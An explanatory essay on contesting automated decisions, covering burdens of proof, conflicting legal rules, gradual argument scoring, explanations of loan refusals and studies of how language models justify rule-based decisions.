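When neither document is stronger, Ms A wins under two standards and loses under the other two, on the same evidence. The model always returns an answer, whereas the grounded extension was empty, but people have to choose the standard and judge which document is stronger.

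Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with a murder trial in which the accused pleads self-defence. One witness testifies that the victim attacked the accused with a knife, and another that the accused had time to run away. The two witnesses are equally convincing. In a criminal court, the prosecution has to persuade the jury that the killing was not self-defence, so the defence succeeds. In a civil case about the same killing, the accused would bear the burden of persuasion, and his defence would fail. Gordon and colleagues do not claim that their three standards match the ones courts use.

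In *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, Prakken and Sartor object that Carneades gives every statement a standard of proof, while the law sets one only for the side with the burden. If self-defence is acceptable at the end of a criminal trial, Carneades treats the accused as having met a burden of persuasion that he never had.

They propose distinguishing default burdens of proof from inverted ones. In a malpractice case, the patient would normally have to prove that the doctor was negligent. Under this default burden, balanced evidence leaves both negligence and the claim for compensation undecided. Italian law inverts the burden, so the doctor has to prove that he was careful, and balanced evidence counts as proof of negligence. Likewise, if the housing regulation makes tenants prove treatment, balanced evidence counts as "not treatment" and the benefit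 ends. If the burden stays with the office, balanced evidence leaves the exception undecided, and the office has not justified stopping the benefit.

Another dispute concerns what should happen to an argument that ends in a tie. Under the best-argument standard, Ms A's evidence of a referral fails, and the absence rule applies as if she had never raised the point. Some logicians find this counterintuitive, because an unresolved doubt about the referral should still weaken whatever depends on it. Gordon and colleagues answer that the standard had already resolved the doubt, because she had the burden and did not meet it. This is a fair answer if the law places the burden on her, but the objection stands if a designer picked the standard for convenience.

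### When two rules conflict

The exception for treatment needs no ranking because it undercuts the rule. Rankings matter when two applicable rules lead to opposite results. Another tenant, Mr G, has a small child and was away for 100 days on holiday. The absence rule ends his benefit, but the rule protecting families with small children continues it. Suppose the council adopted the absence rule in 2024 and the family rule comes from a 2019 national statute.

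Lawyers have three traditional principles for such conflicts. A later rule prevails over an earlier one, which favours the absence rule. A rule from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority, which favours the family rule. A more specific rule prevails over a more general one, which favours neither, because the absence rule also covers tenants without children and the family rule also covers families who stay at home. The first two principles give opposite results for Mr G, so the office needs a reason for following one over the other.

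Software that ranks the grounds for priority in a fixed order can let the wrong rule prevail. The logic behind Gordon's Pleadings Game always put specificity first, so a specific rule defeated a general one even if the general rule came from a higher authority. A council could then escape a national statute by writing a narrower rule. Gordon came to see this as a weakness, and in his later rule language specificity is just one possible basis for a priority rule, along with date and authority.

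Prakken and Sartor had proposed a more general solution in the 1990s. In *A Dialectical Model of Assessing Conflicting Arguments in Legal Reasoning*, priorities are themselves conclusions of arguments, which other arguments can defeat. Sartor shows how this works on a graph. The arguments from the two rules attack each other, so an arrow runs in each direction between them. Mr G argues that the statute has the higher authority, and his argument attacks the arrow from the absence argument to the family argument. With that arrow gone, nothing attacks the family argument, and it defeats the absence argument.

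The office can reply that its rule is later, which attacks the other arrow. Mr G must then argue that authority matters more than date, as many legal systems hold. The office might answer that a clause in the statute expressly lets councils set their own rules for long absences. That could defeat his argument about authority, but he could dispute the office's reading of the clause. If the software had stored "family rule beats absence rule" as a fixed setting, nobody could have raised the clause.

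Rotolo and Sartor hold that a decision between two applicable rules must include a preference for one of them, and possibly reasons for that preference. If the office rejects Mr G's argument, it should therefore name both rules in its letter and explain why the absence rule prevailed.

### Giving the arguments scores

The methods described so far sort arguments into accepted and rejected, sometimes with a group in between. Gradual semantics instead give each argument a strength. Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025) describe them as a fine-grained alternative in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*. A common choice is DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate"), which dates from 2016. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use it to recommend treatments for a brain tumour.

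Every argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, its strength before anyone considers the other arguments. DF-QuAD first combines the strengths of all its attackers into one number, and does the same for its supporters:

*F*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = 1 − (1 − *v*₁) × … × (1 − *v*ₙ)

(This *F* has nothing to do with the one used for the grounded extension.) If there are no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding number is 0. With *v*₀ for the base score, *a* for the combined attack and *s* for the combined support, the final strength is:

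- *v*₀ − *v*₀ × (*a* − *s*) if the attack is stronger
- *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀) × (*s* − *a*) if the support is stronger
- *v*₀ if they are equal

An argument with one attacker and no supporters therefore has the strength *v*₀ × (1 − *a*). Suppose that the base scores are 0.8 for *A*, 0.6 for *B*, 0.5 for *C* and 0.9 for *D*. The calculation starts at the end of the chain:

| Argument | Base score | Strength without *D* | Strength with *D* |
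|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 0.9 | – | 0.9 |
| *C* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05 |
| *B* | 0.6 | 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3 | 0.6 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.57 |
| *A* | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.344 |

If the office ends the benefit whenever *A* reaches 0.5, the letter reverses the decision, as it did with the grounded extension. But this agreement depends on the threshold, which is not part of DF-QuAD. At a threshold of 0.6, Ms A would keep the benefit even without the letter, and at 0.3 she would lose it even with the letter.

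### An exception that holds but does not win

Suppose now that the office accepts everything Ms A says about the clinic. Nobody attacks *B*, but its base score is 0.3, so the strength of *A* is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56 and the benefit ends. This result is legally wrong, because the regulation excludes the days of treatment instead of having officials weigh treatment against absence. Excluding them leaves 85 days, so the rule's condition fails. With these figures, *B* needs a strength above 0.375 to save her benefit, and nothing in the regulation corresponds to that number.

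In Dejl and colleagues' system, a language model estimates the base scores. A model could easily give the exception a score of 0.3, perhaps because few absent tenants are in treatment. That rarity would be relevant to guessing whether an unknown tenant qualifies, but not to a tenant who has already proved that they do.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a tenant claims that he was in treatment and that his home was uninhabitable, with poor evidence for each, and each claim scores 0.3. Their combined attack is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so *A* falls to 0.392 and he keeps the benefit. But he has proved neither exception, and the law does not let him combine two unproved exceptions to meet the requirement for one.

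Part of the trouble is that "strength" can mean several things. In *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, Prakken (2024) measures one kind by counting the ways opponents could successfully attack an argument as the debate grows. He finds that most proposed principles of argument strength fail on this measure. In an earlier paper, he distinguishes logical, dialectical and rhetorical strength, and argues that anyone who designs or evaluates a scoring method must state which of them it models. If an office can't say what its score of 0.3 measures, it can't defend the score to Ms A, and she can't argue that it should be 0.4.

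Numbers suit questions in which considerations add up and a strong one can make up for a weak one. Choosing between two medical treatments is often like this, as is choosing which files an official should review first. Numbers can also help with evidence, since a referral letter and a nurse's statement together may prove more than either does alone. They do not suit questions about validity, exclusions or established exceptions, since a rule that the council has repealed, for example, does not apply even partly.

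An office can score evidence without using scores in the rule itself. It scores how well the evidence shows that the stay was treatment, compares the score with a standard of proof, and passes only "yes" or "no" to the absence rule. For example, the standard could be a cut-off of 0.5 for *B*. Without the letter, *B* is 0.3, so the exception does not count and *A* stays at 0.8. The letter raises *B* to 0.57, so the exception counts in full and *A* drops to 0.

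Even this use of numbers calls for caution. Gordon notes that people usually interpret legal standards of proof as probabilities, but he finds it implausible that judges and juries reason that way. Prakken and Sartor use numbers only as shorthand for comparisons. In their criminal example, the prosecution's argument against self-defence wins outright at 0.95 to 0.05, but not at 0.7 to 0.3, because proof beyond reasonable doubt requires a very large gap. An official could record "much stronger" or "slightly stronger" without losing anything of value, and would avoid the false precision of an entry such as 0.57.

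### Adjusting the numbers to reach a result

When a decision depends on numbers, a person can contest it by asking for different ones. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for them. The method keeps the base scores fixed and gives each attack or support a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies its effect. The user picks an argument and a desired strength, and the program looks for weights that produce that strength. In the paper's example, a film recommender scores a film at 0.827 and the user would prefer 0.3.

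The program first measures how much the chosen argument's strength changes when each weight changes slightly. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to bring that strength closer to the target, keeping them between 0 and 1, and repeats the process until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. Yin and colleagues tested it on randomly generated graphs, some shaped like recommender systems and others like small neural networks. The program reached the target every time, within 13 seconds on average even for the densest graphs. Each target was halfway between the lowest and highest strengths the graph allowed, and the paper proves that such a target is always reachable. The experiments involved no people, and the researchers leave user studies to future work.

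In the absence case, such a search can reverse the legal decision. With the letter in the file and every weight at 1, *A* has a strength of 0.344 and Ms A keeps her benefit. If an official lowers the weight of the attack from *B* on *A* to 0.65, *A* rises to 0.8 × (1 − 0.65 × 0.57), or about 0.504, and the benefit ends. Without any letter, Ms A could keep her benefit by lowering the weight of the attack from *C* on *B* to 0.7, which brings *A* down to 0.488. By choosing the weights, either side can give *A* any strength from 0.32 to 0.8, whether or not the letter exists.

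In the film example, a change of weight can be a reason, because the weights represent how much the user cares about acting or writing, and she is the authority on that. If she says that acting matters less to her than the program assumed, she has given a good reason for a lower score. The weight of a legal exception, however, does not depend on what the official or the tenant prefers. Yin and colleagues' definition of the problem requires only that the new weights produce the desired strength, so a solution can satisfy it even if nobody could justify the weights.

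The search can still show people which attacks to examine. In the version with the letter, *A* is about twice as sensitive to the weight of the attack from *B* as to that of the attack from *D* on *C*, and hardly sensitive to that of the attack from *C* on *B*. An official who doubts the result would therefore do best to examine whether the exception covers Ms A's stay. She might find a provision that limits it to licensed clinics, and Ms A could answer that hers had a licence. If the official writes only that she reduced the weight to 0.65, Ms A can ask why, and the official would need a reason that she could also give to the next tenant with the same papers.

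## When the decision came from a statistical model without rules

Ms A can argue about the absence rule because the council wrote one. A bank that scores loan applications with a trained model may have no comparable rule. The model is a formula, fitted by a computer to the records of past borrowers, that estimates an applicant's chance of default from his details. The bank's only rule may be to refuse anyone whose estimate exceeds a cut-off, and an applicant whose estimate is plainly above it gains nothing by arguing that this rule doesn't apply. In the European Union he may still object. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, tells customers in *Your bank refuses to give you a loan* that they can ask about the logic of a fully automated refusal, state their point of view and contest the decision. To contest it, they need to know what in the decision they could dispute.

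### One refusal, explained three ways

Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults. The model estimates his chance of default at 0.8. If the bank's cut-off is 0.6, it refuses him.

A feature attribution divides the score among his details. SHAP, a common method, starts from the model's average output and adds a contribution for each detail:

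0.4 (average) + 0.3 (defaults) + 0.2 (income) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

LIME, another method, makes slightly altered copies of the application, records how the model scores them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. With either method, Mr H learns which details counted most against him.

A counterfactual describes a similar application that would have had the other result, for example: "With one recent default instead of two, you would have received the loan." An Anchor is a short list of details that almost fixes the result for similar applications. His might be: "When an application like yours shows two recent defaults and an income under 1,000, the model refuses it 97% of the time." (Both of these are invented.)

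The Anchor looks most like a rule because it has conditions and a conclusion. But Mr H can't ask whether it is valid or what its exceptions are, because nobody adopted it. It summarises how the model behaves, and nobody had a reason for making the other 3% exceptions. If he proves that his income is really 1,100, the Anchor no longer covers him, but the model may still refuse him, because an Anchor lists details that are sufficient but not necessary for a refusal. The 0.3 for his defaults measures their effect on the score, not whether they ought to count that much. Kolarova and Schmude observe that explainable AI has mostly supplied this "mechanistic" kind of information.

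### What would make the refusal wrong

Without a rule, Mr H needs some other standard for calling the refusal a mistake. Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, take it from the bank's own aims. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't observe this in advance. They therefore distinguish three decisions, where 1 means "lend":

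- The normatively correct decision is *d*\* = *y*, where *y* is 1 if the applicant will in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is *d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ. Here *p*(*x*) is the true probability of repayment for someone with details *x*, and τ is the lowest probability the bank will accept.
- The actual decision is *d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ. It uses the model's estimate *p̂* and the details on file, *x̃*, and either may be wrong.

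A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from *d*\*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from *d*(*x*). The model estimates Mr H's default risk at 0.8, which means a 0.2 chance of repayment, and the bank requires more than 0.4. If 70% of people with his details actually repay, the refusal is epistemically contestable. If only 20% do but he is one of those who would, the refusal is only normatively contestable, because the model's estimate was correct for people with his details.

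"Normatively" here refers to the bank's commitments, not to law or morality. An applicant who thinks the cut-off is too strict has no grounds for complaint under either definition.

Freiesleben and colleagues then add two weaker levels:

| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether the applicant will repay | Overruling evidence |
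| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what the applicant's details warrant | Wrong entries in the file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision about some similar applicant is wrong | A counterfactual or Anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimate for some similar applicant is wrong | A LIME weight that conflicts with a correct intuition |

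Only the top two levels concern the applicant's own decision.

### Why an odd explanation proves so little

Many researchers expected people to contest decisions by comparing explanations with common sense. A case that Freiesleben and colleagues computed from 1,000 German credit records shows why this is appealing. A model refused an applicant's request for 1,344 but would have approved 1,382. LIME, an explanation method, also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Asking for more money should not make a loan easier to get, so the applicant might conclude that the bank should have approved the smaller request. But it is equally possible that the bank should have refused both.

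In one of the paper's counterexamples, each loan applicant is described only by a number *x* between 0 and 1, which is their true probability of repayment. The bank wants to lend at 0.5 and above, but its faulty model approves applicants between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is refused and discovers that someone at 0.26 would get the loan. She correctly believes that two such similar people should receive the same decision, but the model's error is approving the other person, and her own refusal is right.

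The other methods fail similarly. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME correctly shows that this model's estimate falls as *x* rises, when it should rise. Yet the model correctly approves everyone from 0.5 to 0.7. For an applicant at 0.55, an Anchor might be "approve everyone between 0.25 and 0.75", which is right for this applicant but wrong for someone at 0.49.

Under stated conditions, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if an explanation conflicts with a correct intuition, the model makes an error in some case close to the applicant's. The counterexamples show that the decision about the applicant may still be correct. Most models make errors somewhere, so the conflict is weak evidence that this decision was wrong. The intuition can also be wrong, since a bank may have good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently.

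The German case does not show how often such conflicts occur. The researchers selected the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, and they describe the model as overfitted. It classified about 68% of the test records correctly, while predicting repayment for everyone would have been correct for about 70%. The logical point does not depend on these figures, and an odd explanation can still justify a closer look at the file.

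### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can warrant a reversal. The simplest is evidence of a wrong entry in the file. Suppose one of Mr H's defaults belongs to another man with the same name. He needs to see what the bank has recorded and have the model score the corrected details. If his estimated risk falls below 0.6, the bank should reverse the refusal. He is asking the bank to follow its own model, much as Ms A asks the office to follow its own rule. His argument assumes that the model is reliable, but the bank can hardly deny this while using it.

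Another kind is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the number that starts a random process, so the bank could have ended up with many other models of similar accuracy. Suppose it trains 100 of them, and 40 would approve Mr H while 60 would refuse him. Only one answer is epistemically correct, so at least 40 of the models are wrong about him. In general, if his file is accurate:

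probability that a model is wrong about him ≥ the smaller of the two shares

This bound concerns the models as a group, and the 60 that output a refusal may be right. It also does not determine how much disagreement is too much. The bank could answer that most of its models output a refusal, and Mr H could reply that a bank with such divided evidence has not justified refusing him. Somebody still has to decide who bears the burden of proof. The test also cannot detect a fault that all the models share, such as a bias in the records used to train them.

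The remaining kind is neglected overruling evidence, meaning facts that the model has no field for. Suppose Mr H missed both payments because his employer's payroll system failed, and he paid within days. The refusal may be right given only the details the bank recorded, but wrong once the bank also knows these facts. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base beliefs on all the available evidence.

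They also offer a proof that, with ideal models, more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. If every error counts equally, this is guaranteed only when τ is one half. Suppose 100 applicants look identical, 95 of them will repay, and the bank lends only when the chance of repayment exceeds 92%. It lends to all 100 and makes five mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 50 who will all repay and 50 of whom 45 will. The bank refuses the second group, whose chance of repaying is 90%, and wrongly turns away 45 people. It may still prefer this result, because such a strict threshold implies that a default costs it far more than a lost customer. Carnap's principle still holds if errors are weighted by their cost to the bank, but more evidence can lead to more wrongful refusals.

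### Overruling evidence and unlisted exceptions

Mr H's payroll failure resembles the quarantine that kept Mr B abroad. Both men can accept every recorded fact and still object, because there was no field for what happened to them. They need a person with the authority to consider information outside the software's inputs.

But Mr B and Mr H are asking for different things. Mr B was away for 104 days, but he argues that the absence rule should still not end his benefit. An official who agrees with him recognises a new exception, for which she needs legal authority and a reason that would also cover other tenants in quarantine. Mr H argues that the bank has misjudged whether he will repay. A loan officer who agrees with him is making a better prediction, which the bank wanted anyway, without changing any rule.

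The two arguments also succeed under different conditions. Once an official recognises the exception for quarantine, the rule no longer applies to the case. The payroll failure has to raise Mr H's chance of repayment above 0.4, and may raise it only to 0.35. The bank usually has no model that takes payroll failures into account, so he must persuade a person that the change is large enough. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this often leads to negotiation.

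In argumentation terms, overruling evidence can be an undercutting attack on a prediction. Mary made such an attack before the picnic when she pointed out that the national forecast was unreliable in her district. Mr H similarly argues that missed payments are a poor guide to repayment when the employer caused them.

### What Huang and Grote add

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about counterfactuals through examples. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio, so the bank would do better to ask her to check the record. In another example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the link between veganism and fatigue makes sense in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition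 in which people tend to have too much iron. His condition is overruling evidence, and the counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps him see where that evidence is relevant, provided he knows enough medicine.

Both papers therefore argue that people should be able to see their records and put their own questions to the model. Huang and Grote would allow several questions, with a case worker to help choose them. They accept a limit on how many, because the answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. They also want to stop decision-makers from choosing only the explanations that suit them. Because they treat the two sides as adversaries, they take this danger more seriously than Freiesleben and colleagues, who mostly assume that a bank wants to correct its mistakes, and who leave the adversarial case to future work.

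The papers also set different standards. Freiesleben and colleagues consider what should reverse a decision, while Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to trigger a review. An odd counterfactual can be too weak to reverse a decision but strong enough to trigger a review, so much of the apparent disagreement disappears once a bank separates review from reversal.

Huang and Grote still differ from Freiesleben and colleagues over discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. They argue that he can rely on the counterfactual about race even if the software ranks the extra year of experience as the smaller change. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside. In their framework, the applicant has no ground for complaint if a prohibited detail improves the prediction,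 although they accept that he may have one outside the framework.

Kenji's counterfactual works because a norm outside the model forbids employers to select by race. The counterfactual supplies the fact he needs to argue that the norm applies to his case. "One more year of experience" has no such norm behind it, so it is only advice. Finding the right counterfactual can be laborious. Huang and Grote point out that a model might favour white men without favouring white applicants or men in general, so a tester has to check combinations of details. With ten yes-or-no details, there are 1,023 combinations to change.

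### Checking the output against stated norms

An organisation can write its norms down separately from the model and check the model's decisions against them. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) calls these written norms a compliance contract. Lawyers and developers list the laws and policies that govern the system and turn them into precise requirements that software can check. Staff then review the contract, along with users and regulators if possible. When a person challenges a decision, the organisation treats the challenge as a request to check whether the system met those requirements in that case.

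Their example is Lufthansa's pricing software, which raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. When customers complained, the airline first answered that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The German competition authority held that this made no difference. It cleared Lufthansa because the cheaper seats had sold out and the price range for each class of seat was comparable to earlier years. Aler Tubella and colleagues turn these points into two norms:

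1. The airline must sell all the cheaper seats before it offers dearer ones.
2. The price range for a class of seat must stay within 30% of its five-year average for the same route and day.

To check them, the airline needs the prices and sales from the time of the decision. If the software learns from new data, the airline also needs the version in use then. It does not need to know why the model chose a particular price. A passenger can argue that more expensive seats went on sale too early, and the airline can answer with the sales record.

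Aler Tubella and colleagues want this check to leave no room for interpretation, and they suggest that if a regulator has approved the contract, the organisation could dismiss a complaint by showing that it complied. This goes too far if the complaint is about the contract itself. Somebody chose 30% as the meaning of "comparable", and a passenger may have good reasons to think that is too generous. She needs a way to challenge that choice, just as Ms A needs a way to challenge the office's reading of "the absence".

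Algocate allows more of an exchange. Henin, who has also studied the French system for allocating donor hearts, developed it with Daniel Le Métayer. As Brandes reports, they argue that explanations cannot make automated decisions legitimate unless people can also contest them and receive a justification. Algocate is an interactive tool that produces evidence for and against a decision by reference to norms. For Mr H, an exchange on this model might run as follows, using invented norms from the bank's lending policy:

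1. Mr H challenges the refusal. The policy favours lending to people with stable jobs, and he has one.
2. The bank justifies it by a different norm, which opposes lending to anyone with two recent defaults. It ranks this norm above the one about jobs.
3. Mr H replies that the policy disregards missed payments made good within 30 days, and he supplies his bank statements.
4. The bank must dispute the statements, cite another norm or withdraw the refusal.

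Mr H can answer each of these steps, unlike the model's score. He can argue that a norm applies, that its conditions fail or that an exclusion removes it.

### Does the bank need a complete set of norms?

Freiesleben and colleagues consider the idea behind Algocate sound but the tool hard to use in practice, since it requires a complete logical specification of the norms for a decision and a ranking of the arguments by strength. Yet a bank often uses a statistical model because nobody can write down all the signs that a person will repay.

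The bank needs a complete set of norms to show that a decision satisfies every norm, but Mr H needs only one norm that the decision seems to violate to raise a challenge. The bank can then look for another norm that defeats his argument. An incomplete set can therefore support useful challenges, as long as the software doesn't treat a decision as acceptable just because no norm covers the case. It should report that no norm applies and pass the file to a person.

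The ordering does not have to be complete either. The bank can record the priorities it is sure of, let applicants dispute them, and leave other conflicts to a loan officer. The process is then not fully automated, but overruling evidence also requires a person to judge facts that the model cannot process. The objection is therefore decisive against a tool that must settle every challenge by itself, but much weaker against one that organises the arguments for a person.

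It is harder to decide what counts as a separate norm. If the bank adds "refuse anyone whose score exceeds 0.6" to its policy, almost every refusal will pass the check, and the check won't help Mr H. The norms have to state what the bank may consider and what it owes applicants, without relying on the score. The check works best where such standards already exist. Aler Tubella and colleagues likewise expect their method to suit clear regulations that depend little on facts outside the system.

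### Is a later justification honest?

In Mr H's exchange, the bank cited a norm about two defaults after the model had refused him, but the norm played no part in the refusal. Some would call this a rationalisation, particularly if the bank searched its policy until it found a suitable one.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, defend such justifications by arguing that showing why a decision is correct serves fairness, trust and contestability better than opening the algorithm to inspection. On this view, if the lending policy requires a refusal, the refusal is correct however the bank arrived at it. People accept this elsewhere, for instance when an appeal court upholds a judgment for reasons the trial judge never considered.

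The source of the rule matters, though. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a method that observes a single action of a black box, such as a self-driving car's braking, and uses data to build an explainable model from which to justify that action. Rules obtained this way may match the black box's behaviour closely, but like an Anchor they have no authority of their own. The bank's lending policy has that authority but may have little to do with what the model does.

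If only the score decided the matter, it would be false for the bank to tell Mr H, "We refused you because of our rule on defaults." It could say, "Our model estimated a high risk of default, and we then found that our rule on defaults also supports a refusal," if that is what happened. The bank should also disclose any norm it found that weighs against refusal, such as the one about stable jobs.

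Even a truthful letter misleads if the refusal does not depend on the rule it cites. Mr H could then win the argument and still be refused, just as Ms A would have gained nothing by winning hers if a fraud score had been the real reason for stopping her benefit. The bank can avoid this by committing, before he replies, to withdraw the refusal if the rule does not apply and no other stated ground supports refusing him. An auditor can test whether the bank follows the rule by applying it to past applications. If the model approved 300 people with two recent defaults, and the policy gives no reason for treating them differently, Mr H can fairly object that the bank applies its rule only to people it has already refused.

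## When a language model applies the rule and writes the reasons

A language model can start from the rule, unlike the bank's model, which could only produce a score and left the bank to look for a rule afterwards. The housing office can give a language model the text of the absence rule and Ms A's file, and ask for a decision and a letter of reasons. The letter may well quote the regulation, go through its conditions and mention the clinic, much as a careful official's letter would. How Ms A can contest the decision depends on the design of the system.

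In a direct design, the model reads the rule and the facts, decides, and writes the reasons. In a solver-based design, the model only translates. It turns the rule and the facts into formal statements, in a notation like the rule languages described earlier, and a conventional program called a solver works out what follows from them. Ms A's complaints enter at different points:

| Ms A's complaint | Direct design | Solver-based design |
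|---|---|---|
| "The figure of 97 days is wrong." | The office corrects the file and asks the model again | The office corrects the fact and runs the solver again |
| "You overlooked the exception for treatment." | She points to the gap in the written reasons | An official checks whether the formal rule contains the exception |
| "The clinic stay was medical treatment." | She disputes a sentence in the reasons, if there is one | She disputes the value that the model entered for treatment |
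| "Each day of absence counts separately." | She disputes the model's reading, if the reasons disclose it | She disputes how the formal rule counts days |

With a direct design, Ms A has only the text to work with. The text must include everything the decision depends on, and the decision must really depend on what the text says. With a solver-based design, the result does follow from the formal statements, so she needs to see them and have someone consider whether they are right.

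### Right decisions with incomplete grounds

A model can reach the right decision and still leave out part of what justifies it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-BENCH*, measured how often this happens in what they call rule-governed decision tasks. Their cases concern policies, contracts, administrative regulations and basketball transactions. They gave the rules and facts to six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen3.5, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama families. Each model answered 904 prompts 16 times, which made 86,784 responses. A program then compared the reasoning with a reference justification, using five checks:

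1. Rule use: does the response base each judgement on the rule that governs it?
2. Condition: does it state every required judgement, including those about exceptions, and get each one right?
3. Evidence: do the facts support those judgements?
4. Aggregation: does it combine all the judgements in the way the rule prescribes?
5. Outcome: is the final answer right?

A response has complete grounds only if it passes all five checks. On average, 40.2% of correct answers had incomplete grounds. The share ranged from 24.8% for Qwen3.5-27B to 76.7% for the smaller DeepSeek model, and the larger model did better in each family. The most common fault was a judgement without the required rule to support it. In the contract and basketball cases, the share of responses with complete grounds fell by 6.7 percentage points on average when the relevant passages were inside longer documents, as they would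 be in a housing manual.

In the paper's opening example, two responses correctly reject a claim. One rejects it because the claimant missed a deadline, although a valid waiver excused her. The other acknowledges the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. A claimant who receives the first response can refute the stated reason by sending in the waiver, but her claim still fails for lack of coverage, which nobody mentioned and she had no chance to contest. If she doesn't know about the waiver, she probably won't reply at all.

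An omitted exception also matters because "correct" here means correct on the facts supplied. Suppose a tenant was away for 104 days, 12 of them in a clinic. The office excludes the clinic days, counts 92, and rightly ends her benefit on those facts. She also spent three days in hospital before the clinic, which would bring the count down to 89, below the limit. If the letter leaves out the exception for treatment, she has no reason to mention those days or contest the decision, and it looks right to everyone who reads the file.

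The 40.2% figure comes from a strict standard. In one case, a gpt-oss model had to answer "negative" if at least one of three conditions was contradicted. It judged all three correctly, found one contradicted and answered "negative". The program still marked its grounds as incomplete because its final step left out the other two conditions, although that omission would have done little harm. Without the aggregation check, the average falls to 35.7%.

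The program also made mistakes, and was more often too harsh than too lenient. Human reviewers agreed with it on 84.2% of 360 responses and found about 18% more complete responses than it did. If that ratio held for all the correct answers, the average would be nearer 30% than 40%. This is only a rough correction, because the researchers chose the 360 responses by category, but even at 30%, an office that sends thousands of letters would send many defective ones.

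A second model may not be a reliable check on an office's letters. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 existing evaluators, 14 of them language models acting as judges. They scored each by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a complete response above an incomplete one, which is 50% for random guessing. Among correct answers, the best evaluator reached 57.69%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 53.44%. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges because their instructions told them to allow harmless omissions. A model that the researchers trained on their own labels reached 69.24%, but it still caught only about a third of the incomplete responses.

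The researchers' program could do better because it had a list of what each justification must contain. An office can write such a list for its own rules. For the absence rule, the list would include the total number of days, the days deducted for treatment, the state of the home and how "the absence" was interpreted. If the model must fill in a separate field for each item, a simple program can hold back any letter with an empty field. The entries may still be wrong, but Ms A can dispute them.

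### Exceptions to exceptions

Rules get harder to apply when their exceptions have their own exceptions. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models on such rules and compared them with a rule engine. All three are affiliated with Aethis, which develops the engine and is piloting it in UK immigration cases, so they have an interest in the result. They have published their test cases and software.

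Their clearest example is an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. With ∨ for "or", an applicant passes if:

(hours ≥ 500 ∧ licence) ∨ (age ≥ 60 ∧ ¬orbital) ∨ hours ≥ 1,000

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong answer in 7 of 68 cases, each time refusing someone who qualified. One was a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, who qualified under the last ground alone. The researchers ran each of the seven cases ten times and got 70 wrong answers, so a majority vote among repeated answers would not have helped. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right. On two sets of questions about real immigration requirements with simpler exceptions, the leading models they tested made no mistakes.

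The researchers then changed the prompt, telling the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warning it about chains of exceptions. Opus 4.6 wrongly refused only four people with this prompt, but it wrongly accepted 20, including applicants with 499 hours. Its score fell from 61 to 44 out of 68. The researchers tested only one alternative prompt, and GPT-5.4 made only one mistake with it, so the result does not rule out a prompt that would work.

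The result should still worry an office that judges its software by the complaints it receives. People who are wrongly refused may complain, but those who are wrongly accepted have no reason to. After the prompt changed, complaints would probably have fallen while errors rose from 7 to 24. The wrongly accepted tenants would find out later, when the office asked for its money back.

In April the researchers repeated the original test with the same prompt and the same model name. Opus 4.6 now got 67 of the 68 cases right. GPT-5.4 also improved, from two errors to none on 58 construction insurance cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 slipped from 62 correct to 60 on the spacecraft cases. Nobody had announced a new version of any of these models. Simpson and colleagues also wrote 20 harder insurance cases. Claude Opus 4.7 got 18 of them right, Sonnet 4.6 got 19, and GPT-5.4 got 19 or 20, depending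 on its settings.

This is weak evidence that language models have a lasting problem with nested exceptions. The researchers also corrected one earlier result after finding that their software had cut off some answers, and withdrew another they could not reproduce. The engine's perfect score on the 225 main cases proves little, because its own rules defined the right answers.

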